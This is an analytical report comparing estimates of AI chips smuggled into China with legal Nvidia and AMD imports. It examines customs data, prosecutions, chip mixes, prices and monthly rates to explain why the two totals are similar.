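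The average price of the imported servers would help to distinguish these possibilities. Eight H20s alone cost about $100,000, whereas a server with eight H100s costs $270,000 or more, and most ordinary servers cost far less than either. Chinese customs publish the number and value of the machines, so an analyst can calculate a monthly average. An average near $300,000 would be strong evidence of restricted chips. A low average would be harder to interpret, because the imports could still include a few hundred expensive servers among thousands of cheap ones.

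### Epoch's AI Chip Imports explorer

Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026, combines trade data with domestic production figures. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

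These shares don't separate smuggled chips from legal ones. A calculation based on China's declared imports will count a smuggled server in China's share without identifying it as smuggled, while one based on Malaysia's declared exports will count it in Malaysia's share.

Earlier figures weakly suggest which is closer to the truth. ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports and Chinese-made chips add up to about 1.37 million H100e, or 6.8% of a world total of roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips raises the Chinese share to 10.1%, almost exactly the explorer's figure.

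The match is weaker evidence than it appears. The explorer probably covers part of 2026, and it counts chips by location, while the legal import figure counts them by buyer. Estimates of Chinese production also differ by hundreds of thousands of H100e. If Epoch used its own smuggling estimate to adjust the explorer, the agreement would be circular.

### Searches for individual shipments

Researchers can also search trade records for particular consignments. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. At $25,000 to $50,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain about 270 to 540 chips. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia*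 (2025) had already used export records to trace restricted chips along two of the same routes.

Such searches are better evidence than the Malaysian gap that particular restricted chips moved, because the records name them, but they are far worse for estimating a total. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned, so its search would miss chips declared as "computer parts". The $13.4 million is about 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. Scaling up the 50 shipments would require knowing what share of smuggled shipments have paperwork that names the chips, which would be even harder to estimate than the share of smuggling that is prosecuted.

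The two methods may also count different chips. Every shipment C4ADS found had been declared, so a server export from Malaysia to mainland China would appear in Malaysia's $0.6 billion and not in the gap. The comparison doesn't cover shipments from Vietnam and India.

Goods that arrive in Hong Kong don't always continue to the mainland. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, including at least one that says it gets them from Malaysia. An export record that ends in Hong Kong is good evidence of diversion, but an estimator needs further evidence, such as a mainland import record or a buyer's procurement papers, before counting the chips in China's total.

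## Combining the counts and comparing them with legal imports

The Malaysian customs gap covers only one route, so an estimate for all of China has to come from prosecutions and dealers. Epoch AI combines its two simulations, which have medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, into a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time.

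It makes sense to combine the two simulations because they estimate the same quantity. One estimates how many smuggled chips leave lawful supply chains and the other how many reach buyers in China, and every smuggled chip has to do both.

### How averaging changes the median and the range

Epoch takes a random result from each simulation, averages the two, and repeats this many times:

combined result = w × result from known diversions + (1 − w) × result from dealers

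The paper gives more weight to the known diversions because indictments include specific quantities. It doesn't state the weight, but w = 0.6 closely reproduces the published figures.

The combined median is higher than a weighted average of the two medians, which would be (0.6 × 530,000) + (0.4 × 700,000) = 598,000. A simplified example shows why. Suppose each simulation gives 200,000, 600,000 or 1.8 million with equal probability, so that each has a median of 600,000. Averaging one result from each produces nine equally likely outcomes:

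200,000; 400,000 (twice); 600,000; 1 million (twice); 1.2 million (twice); 1.8 million

The median is now 1 million. When one result is low and the other high, their average is above 600,000, because the high result is much further above that figure than the low one is below it. The range also narrows, because an outcome of 1.8 million requires both results to be high, so its probability falls from one in three to one in nine.

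Averaging the results adds roughly 60,000 H100e to Epoch's median without any new evidence of more chips. Averaging their logarithms instead would be just as defensible and would leave the median at about 590,000 H100e.

The narrower range is justified only if the two simulations' errors are independent. If their errors always moved together, the combined interval would run from about 200,000 to 1.9 million, with a median of about 600,000. The errors are probably partly correlated, because the simulations use different main inputs but both depend on how many of the chips were B200s and draw on some of the same smuggling cases.

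### Epoch, ChinaTalk and CNAS side by side

ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e is about a third lower than Epoch's. The table takes its medians from Epoch's comparison, where the CNAS model's median for 2024 is 136,000 chips, slightly below the 140,000 that CNAS published.

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
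| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (ChinaTalk uses 140,000) | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Epoch attributes the difference mainly to the mix of chips. For 2024, it assumes that about 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s and the rest were A100s. The H100 and H200 share in the CNAS model is 67%. For 2025, Epoch assumes a roughly even split between the B200 generation and older chips. ChinaTalk's 2025 figures average 1.44 H100e per chip, which implies that only about 29% were B200s.

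The mix of chip models explains less of the gap between the two estimates than Epoch suggests. Most of the gap comes from 2025, when Epoch's median is 168,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. If ChinaTalk's 216,000 chips had Epoch's average of 1.71 H100e each, ChinaTalk's estimate would rise by only 58,000 H100e. The other 110,000 H100e comes from Epoch's assumption that smugglers moved 64,000 more chips.

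Epoch has better evidence for its mix. The *Financial Times* found that the B200 was the most sought-after and widely available model during the H20 ban, and most of Megaspeed's missing chips seem to belong to the same generation. But each additional ten percentage points of B200s in the mix adds about 43,000 H100e to Epoch's 2025 figure, and using the factor of 2.3 for ordinary eight-chip servers would subtract about 30,000.

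ChinaTalk and Epoch also disagree partly because they combine the two years differently. ChinaTalk adds the medians (140,000 + 312,000 = 452,000), then adds the two lower ends and the two upper ends to get its range. This assumes that if the true count was unusually low or high in 2024, it was also unusually low or high in 2025. Adding independent random draws for each year would give a median of about 490,000 and a range of roughly 260,000 to 1.1 million.

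### How independent the estimates are

Each median falls well within the other estimate's range, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates share so much evidence. The CNAS figure for 2024 makes up 31% of ChinaTalk's total, and most of the ranges in Epoch's dealer simulation come from CNAS. If CNAS overestimated a typical dealer's sales, all three estimates are too high.

The Supermicro indictment is another shared source. The case accounts for half of the computing power on Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Before the charges became public, Zakaria's median estimate for ChinaTalk was 240,000 H100e for 2025. He then raised the lower bound of his simulation, which moved the median to 312,000. Without that change, his total for both years would have been 380,000, or 82% of legal imports, and he might have found the comparison less strange.

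Epoch's estimate would probably also have been lower before the indictment. Removing Supermicro from the middle-value calculation for known cases reduces the result from 612,000 to about 274,000 H100e if the detection rate stays the same. A careful estimator would have used a lower detection rate, since a huge scheme was still hidden, but probably not one low enough to make up the whole difference.

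Both analysts also used the *Financial Times* report of $1 billion in smuggled chips to estimate smuggling in 2025. Zakaria gave Epoch feedback on its report, as did Grunewald and Fist, who built the CNAS model. That is good research practice, but it makes the estimates less independent.

The Malaysian customs gap is better as an outside check because Epoch published it five months after its smuggling estimate. Epoch's data on who owns the world's AI chips cannot serve as one because Epoch added its estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips to that data on 30 April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). Adding smuggled chips to a later Chinese total from that data will count them twice.

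An analyst also cannot count the smuggled chips by subtracting every known owner's chips from world sales, because an error in the world total can exceed the amount smuggled. Two weeks earlier, Epoch had corrected an error in its treatment of the cloud company Oracle that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, more than Epoch's median estimate of all smuggling into China.

### Seven ways to compare smuggled and legal imports

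The ratio of smuggled to legal imports ranges from about 0.24 to 3.7, depending on what the analyst counts. All the smuggling figures in the table except ChinaTalk's are based on Epoch's medians.

| What is counted | Smuggled | Legal | Ratio | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, ChinaTalk | 452,000 H100e | 463,000 H100e | 1.0 | How much rated computing power did each source supply? |
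| Computing power, Epoch | 660,000 H100e | 463,000 H100e | 1.4 | The same |
| Number of chips | 466,000 | 1.97 million | 0.24 | How many chips crossed the border? |
| Computing power, 2024 and 2025 only | 660,000 H100e | 245,000 H100e | 2.7 | Which source supplied more after the US tightened its rules in October 2023? |
| Chips rated at least as fast as an H100 | about 435,000 | 116,000 | 3.7 | Where did the best chips for training large models come from? |
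| Money | $15–19 billion | about $26 billion | 0.6–0.75 | How much did buyers spend? |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.2–2.6 million TB/s | 7.2 million TB/s | about 0.3 | Which source added more capacity for running finished models? |

The ratio of 1.0 or 1.4 is the right one for a general statement about computing power, but it is very uncertain. Dividing the ends of each smuggling range by 463,000 gives 0.4 to 2.9 for ChinaTalk and 0.6 to 3.4 for Epoch. Uncertainty about legal imports widens these ranges only slightly. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, Epoch's figures imply about a 75% chance that smuggling supplied more than legal trade, or about 65% if the errors in its two simulations move together. ChinaTalk's figures imply about a 50% chance.

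Despite its ratio of 1.4, Epoch says smuggling exceeds "legal channels" only at the upper end of its range, apparently because it includes Chinese-made chips in those channels. Adding about 701,000 H100e of Huawei chips to the legal imports lowers the ratio to 0.57.

Smugglers moved about one chip for every four that Nvidia and AMD sold legally to China, but supplied a similar amount of computing power. The number of chips would matter most to a customs officer or a company designing a way to track chips.

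The ratio for 2024 and 2025 leaves out the A100, A800 and H800, which China bought before large-scale smuggling began. Almost all the remaining legal computing power came from H20s. With ChinaTalk's smuggling total, the ratio for these years is 1.8 instead of 2.7.

Even this two-year ratio hides a large change between 2024 and 2025. Nvidia sold about 163,000 H100e of H20s to China in its fiscal year to January 2025, almost the same as Epoch's estimate of 159,000 smuggled in calendar 2024. Nvidia sold another 60,000 in the following quarter, and then sales nearly stopped. Epoch estimates that 480,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025, about eight times the 60,000 sold legally. The fiscal and calendar years differ by a month, and these figures leave out AMD, but neither could explain a change that large.

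ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that the quality and concentration of a country's best chips matter more than its total computing power for building the most capable AI models. On that view, an analyst should compare only the strongest chips. Legal imports up to the end of 2025 included only one type of chip that matched the H100's arithmetic speed, the H800. Most smuggled chips matched or exceeded that speed.

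But the ratio of 3.7 probably overstates the advantage for training. Training requires a large, closely linked cluster, which a dealer's scattered sales of a few dozen chips each wouldn't provide, whereas a company that bought H800s directly from Nvidia could install them together.

At the Supermicro price of $31,250 per chip, 466,000 smuggled chips would have cost $14.6 billion. At the black-market price of about $41,700 during the H20 ban, they would have cost $19.4 billion. Legal purchases came to roughly $26 billion, including $18 billion for H20s.

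These amounts aren't fully comparable because the smuggling prices cover whole servers, while most of the legal prices cover only the chips. If the rest of the server adds 38% to the price of the chips, as in the H100 cost breakdown, the ratio falls to between 0.4 and 0.55. Even before this correction, smuggled computing power cost $22,000 to $29,000 per H100e, compared with about $56,000 for legal imports. Buyers paid extra for each smuggled chip but got far more arithmetic speed from it.

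### Memory bandwidth and the H20

Memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference, favours legal imports more than any other measure except the number of chips. An H20 can read 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), more than the H100's 3.35 TB/s. ChinaTalk gives 4.8 TB/s for the Hopper generation, which is the H200's figure, and 8 TB/s for Blackwell.

The H20s alone therefore add up to:

1,495,352 × 4 TB/s ≈ 6 million TB/s

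The other legal chips bring the total to about 7.2 million TB/s. With Epoch's mix, the smuggled chips total between 2.2 million TB/s if all the Hopper chips were H100s and 2.6 million if they were all H200s. Even if all 466,000 smuggled chips were B200s, they would total only 3.7 million, about half the legal figure. The mix of chips therefore affects this result much less than it affects the comparison by arithmetic speed, and reversing the result would take a much larger number of smuggled chips.

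A calculation based on utilisation, the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice, gives a similar answer. CNAS assumes that an H100 achieves 12% of its rated speed in inference and 40% in training, while an H20 achieves 80% and 60%. In trillions of operations per second, inference then works out as follows:

H100: 1,979 × 12% ≈ 237

H20: 296 × 80% ≈ 237

On these assumptions, one H20 is as useful as one H100 for inference, although it counts as only 0.15 H100e. If all the other chips have the same utilisation as the H100, the ratio of smuggled to legal computing power, using Epoch's total, is about 0.4 for inference and 1.15 for training. The utilisation rates are rough because they depend heavily on the model and on how many users a chip serves at once.

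CNAS used these rates to estimate that smuggled chips made up 6% of the inference capacity and 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024. Those shares are lower than the ratios here partly because CNAS included Huawei's chips in the total and because smugglers had few B200s that year.

H100e also leaves out an advantage of the smuggled chips. The B200 supports FP4, a 4-bit number format that roughly doubles its speed, and none of the Nvidia chips in the legal count does. Counting the smuggled B200s at double speed would raise Epoch's total to about 1 million H100e and the ratio to just over 2. ChinaTalk says developers already use FP4 to train newer models, though many existing models still use 8 or 16 bits. Its article also lists the B200's 8-bit speed as about 10,000 trillion operations per second, twice the speed Epoch used to convert B200s to H100e. That appears to be the chip's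 4-bit speed, so treating it as the 8-bit speed would wrongly double the B200s' computing power.

### A check from the demand side

In April 2026, the day after Zakaria's article, ChinaTalk published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino. He calculated that China would need about 2.8 million H100e of computing power to run its AI services and train its models. Zakaria had reached the same total by adding up chips, and the two didn't compare figures until both had finished.

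Corvino estimates that inference in China uses the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Business use is the largest item, at about 50,000. Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, so he divides the total by 55% to get 431,000 H100e of installed inference chips.

For training, he starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raises that by half because he suspects underreporting, and extrapolates to other companies and laboratories. The result is 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation, it provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training. The last step is:

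(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 20% is Corvino's guess at the share of all the chips China has bought that are in use at a given moment. He bases it on conversations and on ranges others have proposed, and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible.

To test the smuggling estimates against this total, an analyst would have to subtract every other source of computing power. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports, Chinese-made chips and capacity rented abroad add up to about 2.39 million H100e. The remainder depends almost entirely on the guess about use.

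| Share of chips in use | Implied total, H100e | Left for smuggled chips, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.58 million | 3.19 million |
| 18.3% | 3.05 million | 660,000 |
| 20% | 2.79 million | 400,000 |
| 23.3% | 2.39 million | 0 |
| 30% | 1.86 million | −530,000 |

Nobody knows the share precisely enough to distinguish 18.3%, which would support Epoch's median, from 23.3%, which would mean that no one had smuggled any chips. The estimate of rented capacity, which ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, would also obscure the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates.

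The last step may also contain a mistake. Corvino already allows for idle inference chips when he divides by 55%, and for idle training chips when he assumes they run for four months a year. Dividing the installed total by the share in use at a given moment seems to allow for the same idle time twice. On average, 237,000 chips would be running inference and about 34,000 would be running training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives only 1.36 million H100e, slightly less than legal imports and Chinese-made chips together, so the match with Zakaria's total may be a coincidence.

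Official Chinese statistics point in the other direction. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said that Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) a day in March 2026, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. A reader of ChinaTalk calculated that this would require 7.3 million H100e. Corvino's conversion rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour gives the same result, which is about 31 times his estimate for all inference. The conversion rate is probably the main cause of this gap, since it equals only 222 tokens a second, which is slow for a chip serving many users at once.

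Another reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting legal imports and Chinese-made chips would then leave roughly 240,000 H100e for smuggled chips. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals only 800,000 H100e, less than ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese-made chips alone. Owners of smuggled chips may also not have reported them to the government.

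## Why the legal and smuggling windows differ

In calendar time, the windows for legal purchases were longer than the window for large-scale smuggling. Nvidia could lawfully sell AI chips to China for about 55 of the 59 months from June 2020 to April 2025. The only real gap was the four months between the ban on the H800 and the release of the H20. Large-scale smuggling began around the start of 2024, so it had lasted about 24 months by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk, however, attributes the near-equal totals partly to China having a narrower window for legal purchases than for smuggling higher-performance chips.

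ChinaTalk's claim does hold for chips as fast as the H100. Through the end of 2025, the H800 was the only such chip China had been able to buy legally in large numbers. Epoch AI dates the H800's first shipments to late 2022, and BIS banned it in October 2023, so the legal window lasted a year at most, half as long as smugglers had.

A second legal window for chips of this class opened in 2026 and was even shorter. In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department said that H200 deliveries to China had begun in very small numbers (财新网, *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%*, 2026). Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November. During those four months, China approved imports case by case, and companies had to keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

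Smugglers have been able to bring H100s into China since October 2022, when Nvidia first shipped the chip and the first US controls took effect. By the end of 2025 this smuggling window had lasted 39 months, but few H100s were smuggled in the first 15. A ban on a chip sold elsewhere makes smuggling possible, but buyers also need a reason to prefer the smuggled chip to the one they can get legally.

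### How the gap in performance grew

A US ban limits what Nvidia can sell to China, but the company keeps releasing faster chips for everyone else. Smugglers can try to divert each new chip once distributors outside China have it in stock. The best smuggled chip therefore improves with every generation, while the best legal chip cannot exceed a limit on arithmetic speed until the US government raises that limit.

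The table compares the two, with the H100e per chip in brackets.

| Period | Nvidia's best chip outside China | Best chip on legal sale to China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to October 2022 | A100 (0.315) | A100 (0.315) | 1 |
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | H100 (1.00) | H800 (1.00) | 1 |
| February to late 2024 | H200 (1.00) | H20 (0.15) | 6.7 |
| Late 2024 to April 2025 | B200 (2.3–2.5) | H20 (0.15) | 15–17 |
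| July to November 2026 | B300 (about 2.5) or newer | H200 (1.00) | at least 2.5 |

Between 2020 and early 2025, the speed of Nvidia's best chip rose about sevenfold, from 312 to 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Over the same period, the speed of the best chip China could legally buy fell by half.

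US policy contributed more to the gap of early 2025 than Nvidia's progress did. Replacing the H800 with the H20 made the best legal chip 6.7 times slower, while replacing the H100 with the B200 made the best smuggled chip 2.3 to 2.5 times faster. If BIS had left its first limits in place, Nvidia could have sold China a version of the B200 with slower links but full arithmetic speed, as the H800 was to the H100. There might then have been no gap in arithmetic speed.

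In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) predicted that the gap between legal and banned chips would grow, because the first US controls set fixed limits while the computing power that a dollar buys was doubling about every two years. They expected Nvidia to keep slowing the links between the chips it made for China and leave the rest of the design unchanged. Later in the month the paper came out, BIS tightened its limit on arithmetic speed, and the gap grew much faster than they had expected.

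The average smuggled chip improves more slowly than the best smuggled chip. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia first shipped the B200 in late 2024, and the Supermicro indictment describes B200 diversions starting in April 2025. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were still from older generations, because Nvidia kept selling H100s and H200s abroad until late that year.

Those older chips remained useful. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips still ran mainly on the Hopper generation, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Smugglers' customers could choose between several generations of good chips while legal buyers could get only the H20 or no chips at all.

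The H200 licences of 2026 narrowed the gap, but the rule they were issued under sets fixed limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Unless BIS raises those limits, the gap will grow with each new Nvidia generation. IFP expected the next generation, Vera Rubin, in late 2026.

### Monthly rates

Because the windows differ so much in length, their totals are easier to compare as monthly rates:

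H100e per month = chips bought per month × H100e per chip

The legal figures below come from ChinaTalk's counts and the smuggling figures from Epoch's medians. AMD's chips are left out.

| Source | Months | Chips per month | H100e per chip | H100e per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal A100s | 28 | 7,100 | 0.32 | 2,200 |
| Legal A800s and H800s | 12 | 19,800 | 0.65 | 12,900 |
| Legal H20s | 15 | 99,700 | 0.15 | 14,900 |
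| Smuggled chips, 2024 | 12 | 14,100 | 0.94 | 13,300 |
| Smuggled chips, 2025 | 12 | 23,300 | 1.71 | 40,000 |

Legal imports supplied little computing power during most of the months in the legal windows. The A100 was available for half of the 55 months but supplied only 13% of the legal total. This is the main reason that counting months is a poor way to compare legal imports with smuggling.

The A100 rate is also the least certain. Grunewald and Aird cite two estimates of the number of A100s in China in May 2023, one of 40,000 to 50,000 and the other of 200,000. ChinaTalk's count of about 198,000 matches the higher estimate. The lower one would reduce the rate to about 500 H100e per month. But if ChinaTalk's figure covers only purchases made in 2022, the rate that year was nearly 7,000 H100e per month, which is still only about half the rate for the A800 and H800.

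The H20 rate is better supported. Blablová and Rahman report estimates that Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China in 2024. If nearly all of them were H20s, the chips supplied about 13,600 H100e per month from February to December.

In 2024, smuggling and legal sales appear to have supplied computing power at about the same rate, but the smuggling figure is too uncertain to say which was ahead. Epoch's 90% interval for smuggling that year is 5,300 to 35,000 H100e per month. Its researchers' views also changed quickly. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman thought smugglers had probably moved "tens of thousands" of high-performance chips. Nine months later, Epoch published a median estimate of 169,000 for 2024.

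The result for 2025 is much more certain. Even the low end of Epoch's interval, 15,800 H100e per month, is slightly above the average rate for legal H20s. ChinaTalk's median is 26,000, and the low end of its range, 14,700, is about equal to the legal H20 rate.

Epoch also divides its 2024 estimate by quarter, with 18% of the total in the first and 33% in the last. That would mean smuggling rose from about 9,500 to 17,500 H100e per month and overtook the H20's average rate late in the year. But Epoch derived these shares by assuming that arrivals of smuggled chips followed Nvidia's H100 production with a delay of one quarter, and nobody has observed the increase directly.

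### Number of chips and power per chip

The average smuggled chip had about 1.42 H100e of computing power, compared with 0.24 for the average legal chip. Smugglers moved far fewer chips, but each was about six times as powerful:

smuggled ÷ legal = (466,000 ÷ 1,966,000) × (1.42 ÷ 0.235) ≈ 0.24 × 6.0 ≈ 1.4

There were so few smuggled chips that each would have had to be 4.2 times as powerful as the average legal chip to match the legal total of computing power. In ChinaTalk's figures, there are 0.18 times as many smuggled chips as legal ones, but each is 5.4 times as powerful, so the two totals are almost equal.

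Chinese companies made up for the slower H20 by buying five times as many chips per month as they had of the A800 and H800. Each H20 had less than a quarter of the computing power of those chips, so the total computing power they bought each month rose by about 15%. Smuggled chips, by contrast, became more powerful between 2024 and 2025. Their average computing power rose by about four-fifths and their number by about two-thirds, which together tripled the computing power smuggled per month. The switch to newer chips therefore contributed slightly more to the growth than the increase in number, although this depends on Epoch's assumption that B200s made up half of the 2025 total.

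### Testing the window explanation

Short windows alone do not explain the size of the legal total. If BIS had never banned the A800 and H800, and China had kept buying them at the same monthly rate until the end of 2025, it would have bought about 335,000 H100e after October 2023, instead of the 245,000 it got from H20s and AMD's MI308X. The legal total would have been only about a fifth higher.

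Extending the H20 window by another eight months at the average sales rate would have had a similar effect, adding about 119,000 H100e in 2025.

The performance limit mattered much more. China spent about $18 billion on H20s, or $1.2 billion per month, nearly three times its monthly spending on A800s and H800s. At $30,000 each, the same money would have bought about 600,000 H800s. That would have raised the legal total from 463,000 H100e to about 839,000, well above Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. Nvidia could probably have made that many H800s, because it made nearly 1.5 million H20s, which are also Hopper chips.

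This calculation assumes that Chinese companies would have spent the same amount on either chip. They might have spent more on H800s, which were better value for training, or less, because they would have needed fewer chips. They would also have had less reason to smuggle chips.

ChinaTalk's explanation is therefore right about performance but misleading about time. Smuggling matched legal imports mainly because the US limit made each legal chip weak. The limited time China had to buy legal chips mattered much less.

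### What each source cost

Measured by arithmetic speed, H20s were very expensive, at about $80,000 per H100e. The Supermicro servers cost about $17,700 per H100e on Epoch's figures, even though that price covers the whole server and not just the chips. Using the lower conversion factor for B200s in ordinary servers raises the price to about $19,000.

Smugglers' customers paid more than that. At Epoch's resale mark-up of 1.5 to 2 times, the Supermicro servers would have cost $27,000 to $35,000 per H100e. The black-market sales reported during the H20 ban work out to about $23,000 per H100e. A Supermicro server would have cost as much per H100e as an H20 only if dealers had charged about 4.5 times the manufacturer's price.

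Smuggling seems to add little to the cost of a chip. Grunewald and Aird estimated that diverting chips through a front company that ran a real cloud service would add about 3% to the cost of each chip, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 70%. Their estimate covers only what smugglers need to break even. If it is roughly right, most of the resale mark-up is profit, and dealers could cut their prices substantially and still make money.

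Prices were much higher by late 2026. In October, a Chinese university's procurement result listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). That is roughly $60,000 per H100e, more than twice Nvidia's usual price. Two cards at one university are weak evidence of the market price, and it is unclear whether Nvidia had sold them under licence. But dealers were then asking even more per chip for complete servers, so the low 2025 cost per H100e should not be applied to 2026.

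### Why companies still bought H20s

Chinese companies bought nearly 1.5 million H20s even though smuggled chips cost far less per unit of computing power. The main reason is probably the H20's high memory bandwidth, which suits it to inference. The table uses prices for the chip alone. The B200 price is the midpoint of the range that Nvidia's chief executive gave in March 2024, and the resale prices apply Epoch's mark-up of 1.5 to 2 times.

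| Chip | Price per chip | Cost per H100e | Cost per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, bought legally | $12,000 | $80,000 | $3,000 |
| H200, manufacturer's price | $25,600 | $25,600 | $5,300 |
| H200, resale | $38,000–51,000 | $38,000–51,000 | $8,000–10,700 |
| B200, manufacturer's price | $35,000 | $15,200 | $4,400 |
| B200, resale | $53,000–70,000 | $23,000–30,000 | $6,600–8,800 |

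At resale prices, a unit of processing power cost about a third as much on a smuggled B200 as on an H20, but a unit of memory bandwidth cost more than twice as much. Companies training models therefore had good reason to look for smuggled chips, while those mainly serving users could get better value from H20s without breaking US rules. This helps explain why smuggling and legal sales could both reach high volumes in 2024.

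Chinese chips were a poor substitute for the H20 in bandwidth per dollar. Blablová and Rahman price Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, at about $16,000. Each TB/s therefore costs about $10,000, more than three times the H20's cost. Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 of these chips in 2024, and developers complained that its software was unstable and poorly documented.

Smugglers could not have replaced the H20 quickly. Chinese companies were buying about 100,000 H20s per month, seven times the number of chips that smugglers moved in 2024. A large company could order H20s from Nvidia's normal suppliers in matching batches, with support, whereas a dealer in smuggled chips might have only a few dozen. Grunewald and Aird also expected some buyers to avoid smuggled chips for fear of damaging their reputations.

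### Why little was smuggled before 2024

In their October 2023 report, Grunewald and Aird guessed that only hundreds of banned AI chips would reach China that year, with a 95% interval from 25 to 5,000. Even 5,000 H100s would be about 400 H100e per month, a small fraction of the 2024 rate. Including them would raise Epoch's median total by less than 1%, so Epoch's decision to start counting in 2024 makes little difference.

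The evidence of smuggling available in 2023 involved few chips. Reuters had reported that vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China could easily get A100s in small numbers, and a video on Chinese social media seemed to show someone with four H100s. Some of the A100s on sale may have entered China legally before the first controls.

Grunewald and Aird thought there was little smuggling because Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800, which performed nearly as well as the banned originals. They attributed most of the smuggling to a general shortage of AI chips, and expected almost none if Nvidia could supply enough of the legal models. The shortage also made H100s hard to get outside China, which probably limited how many smugglers could divert.

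Smuggling increased after the H800 became illegal to sell in October 2023, which fits this explanation. It rose from perhaps a few hundred chips that year to well over 100,000 in 2024, by Epoch's median estimate. However, the ban may not have caused the whole increase, because Nvidia was also making many more H100s and Chinese companies wanted more computing power.

Their forecast for 2025 was far too low. They estimated that smugglers aiming for large quantities could move 5,500 advanced chips that year if the US took no new measures against them. The 95% interval was 150 to 200,000. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000, about fifty times their estimate, and the low end of its interval is 110,000. The $510 million worth of Supermicro servers that prosecutors say reached China in a few weeks of 2025 would alone contain about 16,000 chips.

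One reason for the error is the size of the orders. Grunewald and Aird's larger-scale scenario had about two front companies, each buying 8,000 chips a year and sending 80% of them to China. They expected such companies to avoid orders big enough to make the news. If the Supermicro charges are accurate, Company-1 bought about 40,000 chips a year, five times what they had assumed for each front company.

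## How demand changes both counts

Chinese companies' demand, the rules and sellers' supply can each limit how many chips China buys legally. The lowest limit determines the total, so a small legal total doesn't prove that the rules were strict. Demand and supply also limit smuggling, but there the rules make supply harder and more expensive instead of setting a maximum.

### The A100 and the boom that followed

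The count of about 198,000 A100s mostly measures demand, since no US rule limited how many Chinese companies could buy between June 2020 and October 2022. ChinaTalk notes that demand for AI chips was at its lowest when the A100 came out. ChatGPT later set off a boom, but OpenAI didn't release it until the end of November 2022, nearly two months after the first US controls. The low A100 total is therefore weak evidence of how many chips China could have bought.

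Worldwide demand then grew quickly. Nvidia's compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. These figures understate demand in 2023 because H100s were reportedly scarce everywhere.

China bought a fifth of Nvidia's AI hardware while the A800 and H800 were legal. At that share, it would have spent about $20 billion in the H20's first fiscal year instead of $13.3 billion. The difference, about $7 billion, roughly measures the demand that the tighter limit kept out of the legal count. Some of that demand probably went to smugglers. At the Supermicro price of $31,250 per chip, the 169,000 chips in Epoch's median estimate of smuggling for 2024 would have cost $5.3 billion.

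### Orders placed ahead of a ban

Companies that expect a ban buy early, which raises sales before the ban and lowers them afterwards. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new US controls. About $1 billion was for A800s due that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. BIS banned the chips in October, so most of the 2024 deliveries presumably never happened. If the $4 billion had all been spent on H800s at $30,000 each, it would have bought about 133,000 H100e, more than China got from all the H800s it did receive.

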